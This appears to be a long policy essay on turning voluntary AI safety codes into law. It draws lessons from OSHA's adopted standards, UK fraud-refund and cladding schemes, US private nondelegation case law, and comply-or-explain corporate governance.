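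The other 90% of the rules stayed in force, which is a point in favour of copying in bulk. The 1971 package included exposure limits for more than 400 toxic substances. In Bingham's first two years, even as she pushed hard for stricter health rules, OSHA set new standards only for cotton dust, lead, benzene and three other chemicals. If OSHA had written every rule from scratch, workers would have waited a very long time for most of the 1971 limits. The mistake was to give the agency a fast way to adopt rules but no equally fast way to discard useless ones.

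### How "should" became law

ANSI used "shall" for a requirement and "should" for advice. In its 1971 adoption text, the US Department of Labor claimed to have taken only the mandatory provisions, but OSHA's *Revocation of Advisory and Repetitive Standards* (1984) showed that advice had been adopted too. The agency had copied some of it word for word, including a sentence that agitators "should" preferably run on compressed air, water or low-pressure steam, and elsewhere had changed "should" to "shall". It had also brought in advice by citing whole private standards that contained it.

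OSHA maintained that employers had to obey every provision of the private standards it adopted. Employers replied that Section 6(a) allowed the agency to adopt a standard only as originally written, and most of the appeals courts that heard such cases agreed. In *Usery v. Kennecott Copper* (1977), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a rule that scaffolds more than ten feet high "shall" have guardrails, because ANSI had only recommended them. A year later, another court held that a "should" provision remained advisory after OSHA adopted it, because the private body's members had agreed only to a recommendation.

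The advisory provisions then became an obstacle to enforcement. American employers also have a general duty to protect workers from recognized serious hazards, and OSHA had been citing "should" provisions as evidence that a hazard was recognized. In 1980 the review commission ruled that OSHA could not use the general duty against a hazard while an advisory provision on the same hazard remained in force. An employer could therefore ignore the advice without being cited under the general duty.

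In 1982 OSHA proposed to revoke 194 advisory provisions. Of the 58 people and organizations that commented, 18 objected, and 12 of those wanted OSHA to make the provisions mandatory instead. The United Steelworkers argued that even an unenforceable warning alerted employers to a danger. In 1984 OSHA revoked 153 of the provisions. It kept the other 41, though they remained unenforceable, either because employers relied on them for guidance or because a binding rule made no sense without them.

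AI safety codes contain plenty of similar language. If a legislature copied the Frontier Model Forum's condition that reviews "may" lead to a delay, a developer could comply by holding a review and releasing the model anyway. Before the text becomes binding, someone has to decide which provisions are duties and which are suggestions. If the law also imposes a general duty to prevent catastrophic harm, it should state that advice in the code does not limit that duty.

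### Refunds for victims of payment fraud

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, perhaps by pretending to work for the victim's bank. In 2019, a group of British banks signed the voluntary Contingent Reimbursement Model Code, agreeing to refund customers who were not to blame. The code did not protect customers of firms that had not signed it.

On 7 October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made refunds for payment fraud compulsory. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), the two main changes are that the duty now covers every payment firm within the rule's scope, whether or not it had signed the code, and that the firm that receives the stolen money shares the cost with the firm that sent it. Sharing the cost gives the receiving firm a financial reason to look for criminals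 among its own customers.

In the first year, victims recovered £173 million, or 88% of the money they lost to scams that the rule covers. The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* compares this with the 65% that the trade body UK Finance reported for personal accounts in 2024. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR publishes one-year impact of APP reimbursement policy on victims* (2025) compares matching months and shows a rise from 66% to 88%.

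The regulator warns against comparing its figures directly with UK Finance's. One problem is that the 88% excludes claims outside the rule's scope. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Latest APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) puts the year's claims at about 269,000, of which 188,000 were in scope. If the remaining 30% were of average size and none were refunded, victims would have recovered only about 61% of the money across all claims. That assumption is deliberately harsh, since banks may refund some of these claims voluntarily. The older figures may also leave out some claims. The refund rate probably rose, but the size of the increase depends on which claims are counted.

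Credit Connect's *£66m returned to APP scam victims* (2025) attributes the exclusions to the rule's terms: both accounts must be in the UK, a bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, and it need not pay more than £85,000. The PSR had planned a limit of £415,000 but cut it after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. Firms that accept generous terms in a voluntary code may contest the details once they can no longer leave.

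Some evidence also suggests that the rule reduced fraud. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* reports that an independent review commissioned by the PSR estimated that losses fell by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000. Claims fell by around 15%, whereas one would expect them to rise if guaranteed refunds had made customers much more careless. The new liability may not be the only cause, because the regulator had been publishing firms' records on fraud and refunds since October 2023, a year before the rule took effect, and that also put pressure on the worst performers.

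The five voluntary years left an imperfect baseline, but AI codes have produced little comparable data so far. A government that expects to make an AI code compulsory could first ask signatories to report accidents and test results in a common format, so it can later tell whether the law helped.

### Sign the contract or stop building

The Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in June 2017 and exposed dangerous cladding on many other buildings. The government later asked housing developers to sign a contract to repair, at their own expense, the fire-safety defects in blocks they had built or refurbished.

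By mid-March 2023, 39 companies had signed. The housing secretary, Michael Gove, then named 11 that had not and warned that they would be unable to start new developments (Hassan, 2023, *Cladding crisis in UK deal leaves majority of affected buildings 'orphaned'*). The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the legal framework for such a ban did not yet exist, although the Building Safety Act 2022 gave ministers the power to create it. The Responsible Actors Scheme followed in July 2023.

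*The Building Safety (Responsible Actors Scheme and Prohibitions) Regulations 2023* set out how the scheme works:

1. The government identifies eligible developers. The main test covers housebuilders with average operating profits of at least £10 million that developed or refurbished a residential block at least 11 metres high between April 1992 and April 2022.
2. It invites each one to join. A member must sign the repair contract and comply with it.
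3. A developer that does not apply goes on a prohibitions list, along with the companies it controls.
4. Those companies may not carry out major development in England, even through a contractor, and cannot obtain building-control approvals. There are exceptions for emergency repairs and critical infrastructure, among other things.

The profit test uses the financial years ending in 2017 to 2019, so a developer could not avoid the scheme by earning less after the government announced it. If a company winds itself up to avoid joining, the government can treat another company in the same group as eligible.

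By 30 April 2026 the contract had 53 signatories, not counting one that had gone into administration. Most had signed before the ban existed. Some may have signed to protect their reputations, but a threat backed by an act of Parliament seems to have been enough to persuade many developers.

Getting the buildings repaired has been much harder. The table uses the *Developer Remediation Contract Data Release* (2026), which relies on the companies' own reports. It covers buildings that developers are repairing directly. The last column excludes work awaiting official sign-off.

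| Developer | Buildings to repair | Work started or completed | Work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barratt Redrow | 522 | 25% | 10% |
| Bellway | 402 | 39% | 4% |
| Crest Nicholson | 280 | 61% | 1% |
| Taylor Wimpey | 242 | 46% | 18% |
| Telford Homes | 98 | 6% | 0% |
| Weston | 75 | 97% | 67% |
| All signatories | 2,456 | 47% | 17% |

The number of buildings identified for repair is growing faster than developers are finishing the work. In mid-2025 they had completed 516 of 2,026 buildings, according to FPA's *Building cladding remediation update released*. A year later, the housing ministry (MHCLG) reported 596 of 2,621 in *Building Safety Remediation* (2026), a count that includes buildings repaired through government schemes at the developers' expense. Finding more dangerous buildings is some progress, but 80 more completions in about a year is slow.

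Building's *Government commits to fixing cladding on high-rises by end of 2029* reported that at least 29 developers agreed in December 2024 to double their pace and start work on all their buildings by summer 2027. The government needed this second voluntary deal, which suggests that the contract had not set a firm enough timetable. Sixteen months later, 494 of the 1,311 buildings where work had not begun still lacked a clear start date.

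A building ban is effective at getting housebuilders to sign but poorly suited to speeding up repairs, because a government that wants more homes will hesitate to shut down its largest housebuilder over late paperwork or a missed start date. A law that barred AI developers from the market unless they signed a safety code would have the same weakness. It would probably bring in developers that needed the market, but the regulator would also want obligations with deadlines and penalties smaller than a ban for signatories that delayed.

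The contract also depends on finding a solvent developer to hold responsible. In October 2026 the government introduced a bill that would instead require building owners to assess and repair their buildings. According to Legal 500's *Unsafe Cladding Remediation* (2026), the bill excludes buildings covered by the developers' contract because equivalent obligations already apply to them.

### One edition or every later one?

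A law that adopts a private standard can adopt one edition or the standard as amended from time to time. The Responsible Actors Scheme uses one edition for its profit test, which takes definitions from an international accounting standard "as published in October 2017". This makes sense because the test concerns past profits, and a later change in accounting rules should not move a developer above or below the £10 million line.

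OSHA also works with fixed editions. Under its current *Incorporation by reference* rule, it cannot enforce a different edition until it publishes a notice, and only a standard's mandatory provisions are binding. Employers can therefore find out exactly what they must follow, but the text may go out of date if OSHA does not update it. In a proceeding with a 2007 docket number, OSHA was still proposing to remove a reference to a 1969 welding standard. According to the agency's thirtieth-anniversary history, the 1971 exposure limits were still in effect after three decades of toxicology research. State copies of OSHA's rules also need updating. Indiana, which has its own workplace-safety agency, adopted the 1978 revocations in a separate state rule.

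Automatic updating avoids the delay but lets a private body change the law without any official's approval. Suppose a statute adopts the 2027 edition of an AI testing code, which requires six weeks of tests before release. In 2028 the industry body adds a test for a newly discovered danger and cuts the testing period to three weeks. If the statute fixes the 2027 edition, every developer must still test for six weeks, but nobody has to run the new test. If it follows later editions automatically, both changes immediately bind every developer, including outsiders who had no say in them.

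Automatic updating looks especially risky for AI companies' own frameworks, since most of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. But companies can revise these frameworks so often that an edition fixed in law for years would soon be out of date.

A regulator could review each new edition within a short deadline. In the example, it would accept the new test and reject the shorter period. Without a deadline, approval could be slow, as it was for FINRA's Rule 2165. Keeping technical detail out of the statute also helps. The British government expects to use regulations under its cladding bill to require a particular method for assessing external walls, and ministers can amend those regulations without a new act.

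Another option is to let stricter provisions take effect at once and delay weaker ones until the regulator approves them. That would protect the public during the review, but officials would first have to decide which changes were stricter. For example, a developer that replaced a long test with a shorter, more rigorous one could reasonably claim to have tightened its rules.

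## Is it constitutional to let an industry write rules for outsiders?

In the United States, a law that lets a private body change binding rules without an official's approval may be unconstitutional. The Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress and law enforcement to the president. Courts derive the private nondelegation doctrine from this division of powers. It bars private bodies from making or enforcing binding law without adequate government control. Industries have nonetheless helped write rules for outsiders for decades, and most of the litigation is about how much control the government must keep.

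### The codes of 1933

The largest American experiment came during the Depression. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933, a trade association could propose a "code of fair competition" for its whole industry. The president could approve the code if he found that the association was "truly representative" and did not unfairly restrict membership, and that the code would not promote monopoly. The act set no numerical threshold for representativeness. The president could also add conditions or write a code himself.

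Once the president approved a code, it bound every firm in the trade, including those that had opposed it. Violating a code was a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $500 for each day the violation continued. Antitrust law did not apply to conduct that complied with a code. The first code, for cotton textiles, set a minimum wage of $12 a week in the South and $13 in the North, and barred mills from running their machines more than 80 hours a week. The government approved more than 500 codes in less than two years.

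Economists disagree about how the codes affected the economy. *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (Cole and Ohanian, 2004) uses an economic model to estimate that the codes and later pro-union policies explained about 60% of the gap between actual output and its earlier trend. *Was the New Deal Contractionary?* (Eggertsson, 2012) argues that the codes helped recovery because they raised prices at a time of deflation and near-zero interest rates. The evidence that the codes weakened competition is more direct. *Cementing the Case for Collusion under the National Recovery Administration* (Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2013) finds that before the cement industry's code, a plant's prices followed its nearest rival's costs, as expected if the two were competing, and that this link vanished afterwards.

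The scheme ended with *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935). A jury had convicted the Schechter brothers, who ran a poultry business in Brooklyn, of violating New York's live poultry code, partly for letting customers choose individual chickens from a coop. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the convictions. It held that Congress could not let trade associations make laws for their industries, and that presidential approval did not solve the problem because Congress had given the president almost no standards for deciding which codes to approve. It also held that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not cover the brothers' local sales and wages, an objection that would matter little for AI models sold nationwide.

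The government had the final say over the 1933 codes, but the Supreme Court still struck them down, so a modern statute also has to tell the supervising agency what to achieve. This requirement is not very demanding. The Court last struck down a law for giving an agency too little guidance in 1935. A law that told an agency to approve AI rules only if they reduced specified catastrophic risks would probably be clear enough.

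### Why one coal law failed and another survived

Congress tried again in 1935 with an act for the coal industry. It let producers of more than two thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum working hours with unions representing more than half of the miners, and the agreement bound every producer that had accepted the industry's code. All producers owed a 15% tax, but those that accepted the code got nine tenths of it back. This resembled a European extension order, except that no minister had to approve the agreement. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court objected that the act gave power over a business to "private persons whose interests may be and often are adverse" to those of their competitors.

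Three years later, in *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Court upheld a law that depended on an industry vote. The Tobacco Inspection Act let the agriculture secretary require federal inspection at a tobacco market only if two thirds of the growers voting agreed. The Court accepted this because Congress had written the rule and the growers decided only whether it would apply to their market. By the same reasoning, Congress could write an AI testing standard and make it binding once developers with two thirds of training compute consented, though that would give the largest companies a veto.

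In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court also upheld a second coal law. Boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, but the Court accepted this because the boards were subordinate to a federal commission that could approve, reject or change the prices. A producer that stayed out of the code paid a tax of 19.5%. An outsider could therefore face heavy pressure to obey prices that its competitors had proposed, provided that a public body set them.

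### The test today

The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company calculated the figures that the Federal Communications Commission used to set telephone companies' payments into a subsidy fund. The Court allowed this because the commission appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could revise its figures before they took effect.

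The hardest recent cases concern the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit that Congress put in charge of national rules on doping and racetrack safety in 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it. Together with *Consumers' Research*, these cases suggest four questions to ask about any private rule-maker:

1. **Who proposes the rules?** A private body may.
2. **Who approves them?** An agency must, and it must be able to judge whether they are good policy. At first the FTC had to approve any racing rule that was consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, it replied that it could not question the Authority's choice. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, known as the Fifth Circuit, held the arrangement unconstitutional in 2022.
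3. **Who can amend them?** The agency should be able to. Congress responded to the 2022 ruling by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, and according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), all three appeals courts that have considered the new arrangement have accepted it.
4. **Who enforces them?** The courts disagree about how much a private body may do alone.

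An extension order would do well on the second question if officials could refuse an agreement on public-interest grounds, but less well on the third if they could only accept or reject the agreement as written. The electricity regulator cannot rewrite grid standards either, so the power to amend may not always be essential, but Thomas notes that some courts have indicated that it is. Congress could remove the doubt by letting the agency change the text before extending it.

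### Expulsion without review

In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington considered how far FINRA could go in enforcing its rules without the SEC. FINRA had begun expedited proceedings to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage, and the expulsion could have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it. The court found that Alpine would probably succeed in showing that this power to "unilaterally expel a member" was unconstitutional (Sidley, *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update*, 2024).

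The ruling was narrow. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court treated expulsion differently from other sanctions because expulsion forces a company to close its securities business, which a later victory at the SEC cannot undo. FINRA cannot expel the company until the SEC has fully reviewed the expulsion or the time to seek review has run out, but Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* reports that the rest of FINRA's case could proceed. The decision was also preliminary, so it did not settle whether FINRA's other powers are constitutional.

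An AI body would face the same problem if it could ban a developer's releases for a long time. Congress could have the private body recommend emergency bans and let the agency impose them. The agency could then act quickly on a dangerous model without leaving the decision to the developer's competitors.

### Two courts disagree about horseracing

The Horseracing Authority can investigate, demand documents, search premises, impose fines and sue. It had issued 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026. In one case its investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance in a vet's trailer. The Authority accepted that he had bought them long before the ban and forgotten about them, but still fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months. The FTC declined to hear his appeal.

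The Fifth Circuit struck down the statute's enforcement powers in 2024, though the Sixth Circuit had earlier upheld the law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court sent both cases back for reconsideration in light of *Consumers' Research*, and both courts reached the same conclusions as before.

The Sixth Circuit ruled first, on 17 December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority "lacks the final say" over both rules and enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The FTC can re-examine a sanction from scratch. In the court's view, the FTC can also write rules that limit searches and subpoenas, so the challengers had not shown, as they had to, that the statute is unconstitutional in every possible application.

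The Fifth Circuit disagreed on 11 June 2026. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, wrote that review at the end comes too late, because by then the Authority has already searched, charged and fined someone. A person who settles may never reach the FTC. He compared the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing only the fines. He also argued that the FTC could not require the Authority to ask permission first, because Congress had given these powers to the Authority and an agency cannot rewrite a statute.

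The Fifth Circuit is most convincing on lawsuits. The Authority can ask a court to stop someone from breaking its rules, and the statute gives the FTC no part in that decision before or after the case. The Sixth Circuit has a better argument on fines, which the FTC can cancel. It is less clear whether that power gives the FTC enough control when the penalty applies during the appeal, as it does in racing unless an official suspends it.

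Duncan distinguished FINRA from the Horseracing Authority because the SEC can enforce the securities rules itself, take over FINRA's enforcement and remove FINRA's directors for cause. But he expressly declined to say whether FINRA is constitutional. A body modeled on FINRA would therefore be legally safer than one modeled on the Horseracing Authority, but not completely safe.

The dispute may be easier to avoid in AI than in racing. Congress could require the industry body to get the agency's permission for every subpoena, search and lawsuit. That might overwhelm an agency with thousands of racing cases, but a body supervising a dozen AI developers would probably need permission only a few times a month.

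On 15 May 2026, the states that lost in the Sixth Circuit asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, according to the docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The Authority responded on 28 August. Meanwhile the Fifth Circuit had put its own ruling on hold, so the Authority could keep working in most of that court's territory.

### When government supervision protects against antitrust claims

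Even a constitutional scheme can expose the firms that run it to antitrust claims. US antitrust law does not apply to a state's own decision to restrict competition, and private firms can share this protection if the state clearly intends the restriction and actively supervises them.

The Supreme Court explained what that supervision requires in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Practising dentists held six of the board's eight seats. When other businesses began whitening teeth for less, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering them to stop, and many did. The board was a state agency, but the Court held that it had no immunity because active market participants controlled it and no disinterested official had supervised its decision. A supervisor must not be a competitor, must be able to veto or change a decision, and must actually review its substance, not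 merely have the power to do so.

If California let developers write safety rules for their rivals, state officials would have to examine each restrictive rule. Under a federal scheme, any exemption from antitrust law would depend on the statute's wording. Courts sometimes infer an exemption when an agency closely supervises an industry, as they have in securities, but developers would take a risk by relying on that. Thomas wants Congress to write an explicit exception for safety coordination. Congress could limit it to rules and actions that the agency has reviewed, so that a private agreement to exclude a competitor would remain illegal.

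### Delegation in Europe

EU law has a similar limit, which dates from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). European officials had let two bodies organized under Belgian private law run a system of charges on scrap metal, and Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill. The Court of Justice ruled that officials could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, subject to strict supervision, and not a wide discretion to make policy.

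The Court has since been more flexible with public agencies. In 2014 it let the EU's securities regulator restrict short selling in emergencies, because the legislation closely defined when and how the regulator could act. That ruling does not mean a trade association could have similar powers. Under the AI Act, developers can help draft a code of practice, but the European Commission decides whether to give it general validity. This arrangement fits the *Meroni* rule much better than letting the signatories decide that their code binds everyone.

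### The objection to a FINRA for AI

The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free markets and limited government, thinks that agency supervision would not make an AI version of FINRA constitutional. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) relies on the Appointments Clause of the Constitution, which requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers, and the Senate to confirm the most senior ones. Morgan argues that FINRA's officials enforce federal law but were not appointed in this way, so FINRA is already unconstitutional and an AI copy would be too.

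The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar argument in June 2026, though it struck down the Horseracing Authority's enforcement powers. It applied a 1995 Supreme Court test, under which a corporation is part of the government if a special law creates it, it serves governmental objectives and the government has permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The Authority's founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the racing law, and the government appoints none of its directors. The court therefore concluded that the Authority is private and the Appointments Clause does not apply to it. Morgan's article, published two months later, does not address the ruling. But the Washington appeals court did not decide this issue in Alpine's case, and the Supreme Court could take Morgan's view.

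Congress could also meet the objection by making the AI body part of the government. It came close to this in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors. The board is formally a non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints its members. Fees fund the board, and it can offer higher salaries than the civil service, so it partly answers Thomas's argument that Congress will not give a public regulator the money and freedom to hire AI engineers.

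This would mean giving up independence from the president. Thomas wants a private board whose members only the board itself can remove, because presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Morgan objects to that arrangement because he thinks people who enforce federal law must answer to the president. Thomas's proposal also gives the supervisor less control than the SEC has over FINRA's directors, which could count against it in the Fifth Circuit.

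Under the Cato Institute's plan for several private testing bodies, an agency would have to issue any order to disclose documents, pay a fine or stop a release, or promptly review the order before it took effect. Congress could set deadlines for the agency and decide in advance whether a developer may keep its model on the market with extra safeguards during an appeal. This would leave less for a court to strike down, though the agency would need enough experts to know when the private testers were wrong.

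### A checklist for a valid scheme

A US scheme with the following features would be in a strong position to survive a constitutional challenge, though they can't guarantee it, especially while the appeals courts disagree. The last column compares these features with the most detailed proposal for an AI self-regulatory organization.

| Feature | Why it matters | Does Thomas propose it? |
|---|---|---|
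| Congress defines the risks and the limits of the rules | *Schechter* | Yes |
| An agency reviews the merits of every rule before it binds anyone | The 2022 horseracing ruling | Yes |
| The agency can change a rule or write its own | *Sunshine Anthracite* and the 2022 horseracing ruling | Yes, within subject limits |
| The agency controls investigations, sanctions and lawsuits | The Fifth Circuit's 2026 ruling | Partly. It can enforce the rules itself, but the private body can also act first |
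| Expulsion or a long ban on releases waits for agency review | Alpine's case | Not clearly. A model must pass the private body's tests before release, and appeals come later |
| People with a financial interest do not control decisions about competitors | *Carter Coal* | Partly. Independent members have a majority, but developers elect the rest |
| The body is private and closely supervised, or the government appoints its leaders | The Appointments Clause | It chooses a private body, which Morgan considers invalid |
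| The statute gives a limited antitrust exemption | Without one, firms must rely on courts to infer it | Yes, though without detailed limits |

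## Does comply or explain work?

American courts object to private rules mainly when outsiders have to obey them. Comply or explain mostly avoids this problem, because only the reporting is compulsory. A company that never endorsed the code may ignore it, but has to say so publicly and give its reasons.

Comply or explain comes from British company law. In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury, because they worried that people had lost confidence in company accounts. Scandals at the bank BCCI and in Robert Maxwell's business empire drew more attention to its work. The Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance (1992) wrote a code of nineteen provisions on how boards should work. One of them recommends an audit committee of at least three non-executive directors, who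 sit on the board but do not manage the company.

The committee proposed this arrangement:

1. Every listed company registered in the UK states in its annual report whether it complies with the code, and gives reasons where it does not.
2. Auditors check the parts of the statement that they can verify objectively. They can confirm that an audit committee exists, for example, but not that its members are any good.
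3. The Stock Exchange enforces the duty to report, if necessary by publicly censuring the company.
4. Shareholders decide whether the company's reasons are good enough.

Many people regard the Cadbury code as the first comply-or-explain code, according to *Cadbury report*, a page from the accountants' professional body ICAEW. The Cadbury committee thought this approach would work better than a statute, which would set only a minimum and tempt boards to obey its letter rather than its spirit. But the committee also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies did not support the code.

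### From the Stock Exchange to national law

The Financial Conduct Authority now makes the UK's listing rules. Under these rules, a company must apply the broad principles of the current UK Corporate Governance Code and explain how it has done so, but it may depart from the code's more specific provisions if it gives reasons.

The EU added comply or explain to its accounting law in 2006. A company whose shares trade on a regulated EU market must publish a statement that identifies its governance code, lists the parts it departs from and explains why. A company that rejects the whole code must also explain why.

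Germany's version is Section 161 of the Stock Corporation Act, which dates from 2002. Each year, the management and supervisory boards of a listed company must declare whether it has followed and will follow the national code's recommendations. At first they only had to identify departures, but since 2009 they have also had to give reasons. The duty does not cover the code's weaker "suggestions", so Germany avoided the confusion between advice and obligation that caused problems for OSHA. In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that shareholders could challenge the annual vote approving the directors' conduct if the declaration was wrong on an important point.

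Congress also used comply or explain in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes public companies disclose whether they have a code of ethics for senior financial officers and, if not, why not. A broader American rule could still be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of a rule that made companies say whether their products might contain minerals that finance war in central Africa. A law that required facts about testing would be safer from such a challenge than one that made a developer describe its own model as unsafe.

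### What 245 British companies did

A company can respond to a comply-or-explain rule by complying, by giving an informative explanation, or by giving an empty explanation or none. High compliance alone does not show that comply or explain works, because a compulsory rule would produce that too. The case for it depends on the companies that explain informatively, because they have found a better arrangement for their circumstances and can say what it is.

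*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. It found that compliance was rising, but that companies that did not comply often gave standard explanations. The detailed figures here come from an earlier working paper (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005), which covers eight provisions and 1,286 annual reports.

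Average compliance with a provision rose from 77% in 1998 to 91% in 2004. The share of companies that followed all eight provisions rose from under 10% to 56%. The biggest change concerned directors' contracts. Initially, 35% of companies kept notice periods to a year or less, as the code recommended, but 80% did so by the end.

The explanations were much less impressive. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues counted an explanation as informative if it contained specific, verifiable facts about the company. The table gives their rough summary for most provisions.

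| What the company did | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Complied | 90 |
| Departed and gave a specific explanation | 2 |
| Departed and gave a general explanation | 6 |
| Departed and gave no explanation | 2 |

Some explanations were specific. In 2002 the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline said it kept its executives on two years' notice partly because the contracts stopped them from taking its intellectual property to a competitor. In 1999 Reuters had no senior independent director and explained only that it considered the appointment "to be unnecessary at present", a reason any company could have given for not following any provision.

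The economists did not judge whether a specific reason was a good one, so two in 100 may be too high. They also found that companies rarely improved a poor explanation. Most repeated it each year until they complied fully. This suggests that investors, if they pressed companies at all, pressed them to comply rather than to give better reasons.

A 2009 study for the European Commission, led by the consultancy RiskMetrics, examined 270 listed companies across 18 member states. It concluded that the companies had not adequately explained more than 60% of their departures from recommendations.

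### More departures in 2026

The FRC publishes the UK code and reviews a sample of annual reports each year. According to its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), the number of companies reporting at least one departure fell from 73 in 2022 to 25 in 2025. Many companies used to depart from the provision on executives' pensions, but only three did in 2025, which probably explains part of the fall.

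The number then rose to 39 out of 100 in the 2026 review, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026). The FRC draws a new random sample each year, but if the true rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap this large between 25 and 39 only about one time in thirty. The 2026 review was also the first to cover a revised version of the code. Earlier years are harder to compare because IR Society's *FRC’s latest review of corporate governance reporting* (2024) gives that year's sample as 130 companies, not 100.

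The FRC welcomes departures when a company explains them well, so a rise in departures is not necessarily bad. In 2026, more than thirty years after the Cadbury report, nearly all the companies that departed from a provision identified it. But according to Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026), the FRC still thought the explanations could be better. It had said the same in 2024, and FM magazine's *UK FRC* quotes an earlier review that found unexplained departures and "boilerplate reporting".

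Supporters reply that flexibility allows a code to set more demanding standards than hard rules could. Sir Win Bischoff, the FRC's chairman, makes this argument in *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015), and adds that 94% of companies met all of the code's provisions, or all but one or two, in 2014. This is a reasonable defence, because legislators might not have forced every company to adopt provisions that most companies accepted voluntarily. But the compliance rate doesn't measure whether companies with the recommended committees were better run, since a board can appoint the right number of independent directors and then ignore them.

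### Shareholders have votes and something to lose

The Cadbury committee relied on shareholders because they had a reason to read the statement and the power to act on it. They lose money if the company fails, and they can sell their shares or vote against the directors. Large investors also get voting recommendations from firms called proxy advisers. Legal 500's *Corporate Governance Key Updates* (2026) reports that one of them, Glass Lewis, recommends voting against the chair of an audit or pay committee that has too few members.

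Shareholders do not always use this power. The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues studied, and had no non-executive directors. Its explanations were poor or missing, but investors apparently did not object while the business did well. In 2004 it took over a rival, Safeway, and then issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, followed by three more in quick succession. Shareholders demanded changes only after these warnings, and the company appointed five non-executive directors between March and September 2005. In the year to July 2005, its shares underperformed the main London index by nearly 40%.

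Investors may have been missing useful information. The economists compared shares of companies that complied or gave specific explanations with shares of companies that gave general explanations or none. The first group returned 5% a year more, and the gap exceeded 12% when the economists adjusted for company size and the ratio of accounting value to market value. Such a large gap over a few years could have other causes, and the adjustment left out momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising. Still, probably few investors were choosing shares by the quality of the explanations.

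### Who would read an AI developer's explanation?

Shareholders would be even less reliable in AI, because most of the harm from a catastrophic accident would fall on other people. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and skipping a safety test earns it $1 billion but adds a 0.1% chance of an accident that causes $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, so skipping the test is a bad decision for society. But shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $500 million. On average they gain at least $500 million by skipping the test, so a well-informed shareholder might be content with a very weak explanation.

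Some shareholders would have little influence even if they objected. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. Investors that own shares across the economy have more reason to care about damage to other companies, but they would still have to outvote shareholders who cared only about the developer.

Customers, employees and journalists could also read the explanations. They would often be better informed than they are now, because a common code would let them compare developers provision by provision. But few customers could tell whether a biological-risk test was adequate, and people harmed by an accident might never have dealt with the developer.

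That leaves a public regulator as the main reader of the explanations. The FRC samples 100 companies from a much larger market, but a regulator with only a dozen frontier developers to oversee could read every explanation closely and question the people who wrote it. The duty would also have to apply to any developer that trained or sold a sufficiently powerful model. If it depended on a stock-market listing, as in Britain, a developer could escape it by staying private.

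California's SB 53 comes close to comply or explain. It requires large developers to describe how they use recognized standards, but not to explain why they reject a particular provision of a code. Neither Thomas's plan for an AI self-regulatory organization nor the Cato Institute's alternative relies on comply or explain.

### One provision, two explanations

Suppose an AI safety code contains this provision: "An independent organization should test a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before more than 100 employees can use it." Internal use matters because a model can cause harm before its public release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A developer decides not to follow the provision, and the law requires it to explain why. It could write:

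> Safety is central to everything we do. Our own experts tested the model thoroughly, and we concluded that external testing was not necessary at this stage.

Or it could write:

> On 3 March we gave 900 employees access to our new model before any outside organization had tested it. The testing firm we had hired withdrew on 24 February after a security breach, and its replacement cannot start until 17 March. Until the new firm reports, the model has no internet access, we record every session, and no task may run for more than an hour without a person's approval. A team that did not train the model has run the eleven tests the first firm had planned. The model did better than its predecessor on one, which involves finding software flaws, so we have blocked that use. The new firm will report by 7 April.

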